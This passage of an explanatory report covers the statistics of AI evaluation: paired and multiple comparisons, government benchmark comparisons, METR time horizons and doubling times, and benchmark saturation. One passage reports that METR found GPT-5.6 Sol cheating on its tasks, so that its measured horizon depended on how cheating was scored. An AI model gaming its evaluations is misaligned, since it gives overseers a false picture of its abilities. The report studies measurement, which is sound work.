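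Comparing many models at once creates further false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models and applies them to six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, an evaluator who tested each pair at the 5% level would find 0.75 false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so each pair is tested at about the 0.3% level. The split of 18 to 6, which has a probability of 2%, is significant if A and B are the only models compared, but not if they are two of six.

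### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

If each model always gave the same answer to the same task, A would certainly be better on these 200 tasks, since it solved 12 more. The standard error of 2.4 points would then describe only the uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to them.

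Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because answers vary between runs, while generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the suite includes. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but more runs per question can narrow them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

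Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this is the educational-testing formula for capabilities with the steepness a fixed at 1, so the chance of success depends only on the gap between the AI model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. The method is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed number and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Fitting that curve lets the evaluator estimate how an AI model would do on new questions from the same source.

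Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the curve, and evaluators can only partly check these assumptions.

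The fitted model also gives information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both the table questions and the logical fallacy questions. Compared with the fallacy set, the models answered each table question more consistently across repeated runs, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for extra runs should therefore add new questions to the table set and repeat the existing ones in the fallacy set.

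The distinction matters for government results too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives this Chinese open-weight model a score of 21.4 ± 0.9% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on 41 software flaws. A standard error of 0.9 points would normally require about 2,000 independent results. The suite gets near that number only by counting the 16 milestones for each flaw, or repeated runs, as separate evidence. If each flaw counted as one all-or-nothing result, the standard error would be 6.4 points. The 0.9-point figure may be reasonable for these 41 flaws, but it is probably much too small for exploit development in general.

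### A government comparison: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested as of May 2026, with leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and fixed the list before seeing the results. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a set with restricted access. On agent tasks, all models had the same simple scaffold and token budgets. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

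| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
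| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results with the formula from the simple mixed model above, giving each domain equal weight. On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and V4 scored 800 ± 28. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

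The length of that lag is in dispute. CAISI interprets DeepSeek's own results as putting V4 level with models about two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains its own capabilities index, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

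Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large gap CAISI found to three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The table supports their point, since V4 averages 0.7 points more than Opus 4.6 on the other six benchmarks. The three they identify also carry half the total weight, because hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each.

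That does not justify leaving them out. CAISI's advance commitment was meant to prevent dropping benchmarks after seeing the results, and several of the other six leave little room for higher scores. But the combined score assumes that a less able model does worse on every kind of task, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. The margin of ±28 points does not include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, which is probably the largest source.

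*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that the choice of benchmarks matters. Open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open models train more towards public tests, though faulty hosting by outside companies could also widen the gap on private ones. Faulty hosting cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 itself. V4 beats GPT-5.5 on none of CAISI's nine benchmarks, which is good evidence that GPT-5.5 is ahead. The evidence for a lag of eight months is much weaker, because that estimate depends on which benchmarks are used.

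CAISI could make the individual comparisons more precise by publishing paired standard errors. Its GLM-5.2 assessment gives FrontierScience scores of 79.0 ± 2.9% for GPT-5.5 and 73.5 ± 3.1% for V4. Readers can calculate only the unpaired standard error of the 5.5-point gap from these figures. It is 4.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the models' results were as strongly correlated as in the worked example, the paired standard error would be 2.1 points, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

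### What a valid difference leaves open

Even a difference well outside the paired error may reflect unequal **elicitation**. Brand and Lambert object to CAISI's common scaffold for this reason, and want each model tested in the scaffold it was trained in, with its own prompts. Small choices can matter even without a scaffold. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Statistics cannot detect this problem, because a poor set-up lowers a model's score consistently.

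A higher score on hacking tasks also does not necessarily mean more **real harm**. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of another Chinese model by the British and American institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and a ranking by risk from public access could be different.

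**The ranking may change outside the suite**, even within one field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, which AISI selected from a suite of 96 so that it could include older results. On these tasks, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released five months earlier. In the long network attack, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released two months before Opus 4.5 and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

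## Drawing a capability trend from repeated runs

To draw a trend, an evaluator needs a scale that works for models released years apart. Percentage scores are poorly suited to this because they stop at 100%, and the step from 40% to 50% may take more or less progress than the step from 80% to 90%. METR instead converts each model's results into a time horizon, which has no upper limit and uses a unit people know from their own work.

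### From runs to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality checks.

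Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and log is the natural logarithm. This is the educational-testing formula again, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

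METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where S is the observed success rate on a task and w is its weight. The weight is 1/√m for a task from a family of m similar tasks. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, and not 16 times as much.

Rearranging the curve gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

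For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is

12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours.

These numbers are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were 12 hours and about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) points out that this curve has only two parameters and can't fit high and low success rates independently, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. On the curve above it would be about 20 seconds. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would be enough to distort the result.

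Even at its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's curves were right. METR accounts for this dependence in its confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts.

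### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date.

If the date is in months, the doubling time is 1/b months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates the doubling time at about four months.

The estimated doubling time for horizons depends on the period measured. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every 210 days, and 6.5-fold if they double every 135 days.

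Fitting the trend to a recent window shows whether progress has sped up, but the window contains few models, so one noisy horizon estimate can change the result a lot. For example, the longest estimated horizon might grow from 2 to 12 hours in six months, when the true value of the latest one could be anywhere from 6 to 24 hours.

| True horizon at the end | Doublings in six months | Doubling time |
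|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| 12 hours | 2.6 | 2.3 months |
| 24 hours | 3.6 | 1.7 months |

Measurement error at real endpoints can make a trend even more uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five-hour figure is exact, the doubling time between these two models could be anything from about 20 days to two and a half years. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks.

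The problem is smaller in a longer series. Suppose nine models are released three months apart and their horizons double every four months. If the last horizon is measured at twice its true value, the fitted doubling time is 3.7 months instead of 4. If it is measured at half, the fitted doubling time is 4.4 months.

A doubling time summarises past growth, so anyone who extends the trend needs a separate argument for why growth will continue at that rate. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential growth for AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. But Moss fitted four reasonable trend models to the data from Time Horizon 1.1, and all four fitted about equally well but diverged sharply after the last data point.

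### How far the horizons can move

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, but other shapes are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses data from a set of mathematical programming puzzles to fit both METR's logistic curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

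METR's own checks show how much the choices matter for a strong model. The table gives alternative estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks and correct the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

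Doing better on easy tasks can shorten a model's 50% horizon by three hours, because the fitting formula heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the best fit is a shallow curve that predicts such failures. A shallow curve also falls slowly on harder tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When the easy failures disappear, the curve becomes steeper, the 50% horizon shrinks and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

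The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks simply have a large influence. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

The correction for human times is the least certain row. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's best guess is that the correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

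*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, also examines how long the tasks take humans. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, whereas the post accounts for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed. Including this uncertainty in task length widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task on which many people give up is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest.

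That correction shifts the horizons in the opposite direction from METR's, so it's hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. It would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is less than about 12 days for a doubling time of four months.

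### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty, so a model would need to improve as much to get from 3 to 30 minutes as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models had solved it, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to be curved instead of requiring a straight line.

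The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. For an AI model, a 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. Two models that are ten times apart on METR's chart may therefore differ a little or a lot in ability, depending on where they are on the chart.

To check their method, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures they used, but the margin was too small to be conclusive for most individual models. The gains came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction affects the early part of the trend more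 than the recent part.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability before converting it into human time. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight line may therefore reflect general ability on the suite, with hours as a somewhat misleading label. This supports using the chart to follow progress but casts doubt on reading a particular horizon as a number of hours.

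The straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time may not hold for new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should continue for tasks longer than the current ones. Human time also predicts AI success poorly in some other fields, and they cite METR's own attempt with video understanding and a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An evaluator who builds a time-horizon suite for another field should therefore plot difficulty against human time before drawing any trend.

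### Why the slope is steadier than the level

Doubling times survive these corrections better than horizons do because many errors affect all models alike. If every horizon is too long by the same factor c, then

log₂(ch) = log₂ c + log₂ h.

The whole line moves up by log₂ c and its slope stays the same. Such an error still affects forecasts of when models will reach a particular horizon. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months, and a factor of 10 by about 13.

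Freezing the suite makes many of the errors common to all models. Each model attempts the same tasks with the same recorded human times, so a task that METR has timed badly is equally mistimed for a model from 2024 and one from 2026. If METR picked new tasks for each release, each set would have its own timing errors, which would directly affect the slope of the trend.

The protection is incomplete, because short tasks largely determine where a weak model's curve crosses 50%, while long tasks largely determine it for a strong model. An error that affects only long tasks will therefore change the slope of the trend line. Suppose the measured horizon doubles six times in two years, but the latest horizons are too long by a factor of two while the earliest are correct. The true number of doublings is then five, and the doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 4.

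METR's regularisation mistake was of this type. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. ErnestScribbler describes another possible case. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for other tasks, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. This hasn't been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

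### A second series from the British government

An independent series on different tasks would help show whether the growth is specific to METR's suite. AISI has tested leading models since November 2023. Its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finds rapid improvement in every area AISI tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by the time of the report.

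AISI's series supports METR's on the direction of change, but the two rates are hard to compare. A rise from 10% to 50% on tasks of one length is a ninefold rise in the odds of success. On METR's curve, this means a ninefold longer horizon if the slope is 1 and a nearly 40-fold longer one if the slope is 0.6. The gap between eight months in one series and four in the other could reflect different fields, periods or measures, as well as a real conflict between their estimates of the speed of progress.

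### Do the horizons hold for real work?

The strongest recent challenge to METR's chart comes from companies' records of their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, for the same models, benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier as of September 1, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks no longer than about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

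Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a program can grade.

The companies' own statements mostly support his claim that a gap exists. His OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance is still uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

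That percentage allows a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. If a typical task in this group takes 2.8 hours and the slope is 0.6, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 2.1 hours and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, close to Naam's. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. Naam's figure is plausible, but one success rate can't confirm it.

OpenAI also counts some tasks completed with human help as successes. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the company's September data needed at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so the gap in unassisted work could be larger than Naam calculates. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes, which could shift the success rate in either direction.

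The September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), states that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a short 80% horizon because a system can complete some very long tasks while failing many shorter ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and states that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. That finding fits Naam's general picture but doesn't establish whether the horizon is 9 minutes or 90 minutes.

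Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that his benchmark figures may rest on an unsuitable measure. He converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR horizons, and METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation. There is a gap even without that figure, since METR's directly estimated 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, a model from February, is about six times the 12 minutes at OpenAI.

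Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for those same models.

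The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, because the idea is wrong or the data doesn't exist. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap at 80%, even with no difference in ability. Comparing the 50% horizons would be a fairer test.

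METR also concedes much of the objection when describing its method. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which is consistent with ratios as large as Naam's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at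 coding.

Naam's claim about growth is more damaging than his claim about levels, because METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields and its chart is useful mainly for the slope. But June to October is only four months. At METR's rate the horizon would double once in that time, and a twofold error in either endpoint could hide that doubling completely. The tasks also change. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents increasingly complex work, so success rates at a given length could stay flat while the agents improve. Naam's data come from work that people actually want done, but they lack the fixed set of tasks needed to separate a change in the models from a change in what people ask of them.

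## Keeping a trend line valid when the suite saturates

A trend line can show progress only while the newest models still fail some of the tasks. Once they solve nearly all of them, the suite's owner has to add harder tasks while keeping new scores comparable with earlier ones.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They measure this with

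R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α),

saturation index = e^(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, n is the number of tasks, and R is the gap between the two models in standard errors. The index is 1 if the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation.

The exponent α determines how much weight the number of tasks gets. At α = 1 every task counts fully, as in the usual formula for an unpaired comparison. The default of 0.5 replaces the number of tasks with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never register as saturated.

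Suppose the best model scores 97% on 400 tasks and the fifth-best scores 94%. With the default α, the 400 tasks count as 20, so the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points and the index is 0.81. If every task counts fully, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is 0.01. The same scores can therefore indicate high saturation or almost none, depending on α.

The default is probably too pessimistic. After Miller's correction for related questions, the 9,622 questions in the reading test DROP were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, but the default would count them as 98. A paired comparison would separate the models even better. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking suites than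 for deciding whether a particular suite is saturated.

The index also can't distinguish a suite that is too easy from one that is too hard for every current model. If the five best models score between 30% and 33% on 400 tasks, the default index is 0.96, higher than for the models near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and expect that a new kind of model could end it. Their formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index can be high in both cases. An owner should read the index alongside the raw scores, since only the easy suite needs harder tasks.

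### Which suites saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the default index to 60 text benchmarks and found high saturation in 29, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. The number with no room left for improvement is probably lower, because of the choice of α and because the index mixes saturation with stagnation.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age remained a predictor when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The 43% matters more to a suite's owner than the difference, because it means a suite may need a successor within two years of its release.

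Larger suites were less saturated, partly because the index falls as the number of tasks grows, even if scores stay the same. With scores of 97% and 94%, the index would be 0.81 for 400 tasks and 0.12 for 40,000. More tasks help separate models that are close together, but they don't add room for improvement above 97%, so a bigger suite of equally easy tasks only postpones the problem.

Several features that designers might rely on to delay saturation made little difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks were less saturated mainly because they were newer. Keeping the tasks private had no measurable effect, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private tasks. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that putting effort into difficult tasks delays saturation more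 than changing the format does.

Saturation may also mean that models have mastered what the suite tests. The owner can then keep the suite as an inexpensive check that new models haven't lost the ability. To keep the trend line valid, Akhtar and colleagues recommend that owners decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark.

### METR's suite at its upper limit

A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to estimate it have a maximum length. In March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, and none took a person longer than 30 hours. According to The Decoder, only five took 16 hours or more. Cotra adds that human times are guessed instead of measured more often for the long tasks than for shorter ones.

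A strong model's horizon therefore depends heavily on a few tasks. Suppose the five longest tasks all take 20 hours and alone determine the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, a model that solves two of them has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and one that solves three has a horizon of 39 hours. The real estimate is steadier because it also uses the rest of the suite, but this means extrapolating from shorter tasks.

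As a result, the choice of curve matters more. METR refitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the suite, with 11 other methods. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others smoothed the observed success rates. The model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most other models' horizons varied less. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 1.5 equals about 2.3 months of progress.

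METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does for its published horizons, apparently adds more noise than information. An owner could switch to a common slope by recalculating the old horizons from stored results, without new runs.

As a simple check for exaggerated task lengths, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and affected older models less. A 15% cut equals about one month of growth on the trend line. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't explain horizons of that length.

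On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the model. An evaluator can still report a lower bound, but it doesn't give the trend line a definite point to pass through.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two figures are about 18 months apart on the trend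 line.

Scoring rules affect results on any suite, but they matter more when the suite saturates. If a model appears to succeed on most tasks of every length, the fitted curve hardly falls within the tested range and crosses 50% far beyond it. Adding longer tasks, with enough honest failures among them, would bring the crossing point back within the range where METR has data.

### How METR extended the suite

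METR had already extended the suite once. Most of the tasks driving the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so it had to add much longer ones, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, also dropped some flawed tasks. METR had first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, with signs of a faster pace since 2024 based on only six models. Results from the enlarged suite supported the faster pace. METR still displays the original series next to the new one, so readers can see how the change affected the results.

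Version 1.1 reached its limit within months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the results showed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

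That is a tenfold increase a year, compared with eightfold for a doubling time of four months. It also fits the older measurements. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours in September, when Astra appeared. This is weak confirmation because the February figure was so imprecise.

The extension was also necessary for testing forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Most of that range lay above 16 hours, where the old suite could not have tested her prediction.

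Adding tasks that are both longer and more open-ended makes the trend harder to interpret. If the new tasks are messier than old ones of the same length, agents will do worse on them and the line will bend downwards even if model progress has not slowed. If METR's estimates of the new task lengths are too high, the line will bend upwards. The suite's owner can check for both effects by plotting a separate line for the old tasks, using models that have not yet saturated them.

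Some of the new tasks may never fit on the same trend line. In one task, a model designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge it. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. These grades show improvement but don't give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

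### AISI's hacking tasks and their token cap

The hacking suite of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed a similar course. AISI first estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Models have since reached nearly 100% success on the suite's longest tasks, so it can no longer measure how fast models are improving.

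AISI limits each attempt in this series to 2.5 million tokens, so the series tracks what models can do within that budget, which can be far below what they could do with more. In AISI's example, a model that might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million tokens would succeed about 7% of the time under the cap.

The token cap can make the doubling time look too long, because newer models gain more from larger token budgets. It can also make the doubling time look too short if a new model uses fewer tokens than its predecessor and so finishes tasks on which the older model ran out. The measured horizon would then grow even if both models could solve the same tasks without a cap.

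Raising the token cap now would not fix the suite's saturation. Newer models already solve nearly everything with 2.5 million tokens, so they would gain almost nothing from 50 million, while older models would improve. That would shrink the gap between them and make growth look slower than it was. AISI therefore needs harder tasks first, and can set a higher token cap for the version of the suite that contains them.

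### How little time an owner may have

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, rose from about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the later score to 98% and labels the benchmark as version 2. The 2025 and 2026 scores therefore come from different versions, though the revision is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

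A suite measures progress best while leading models score near the middle of its range. If the odds of success on Tier 4 grew at a steady rate, the best score rose from 20% to 80% in only about six months. OpenAI also reports 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had recorded 21.4% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A suite owner who waits until scores reach 90% to start writing harder tasks will probably finish too late to connect them to the old ones.

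### Linking an old suite to a new one

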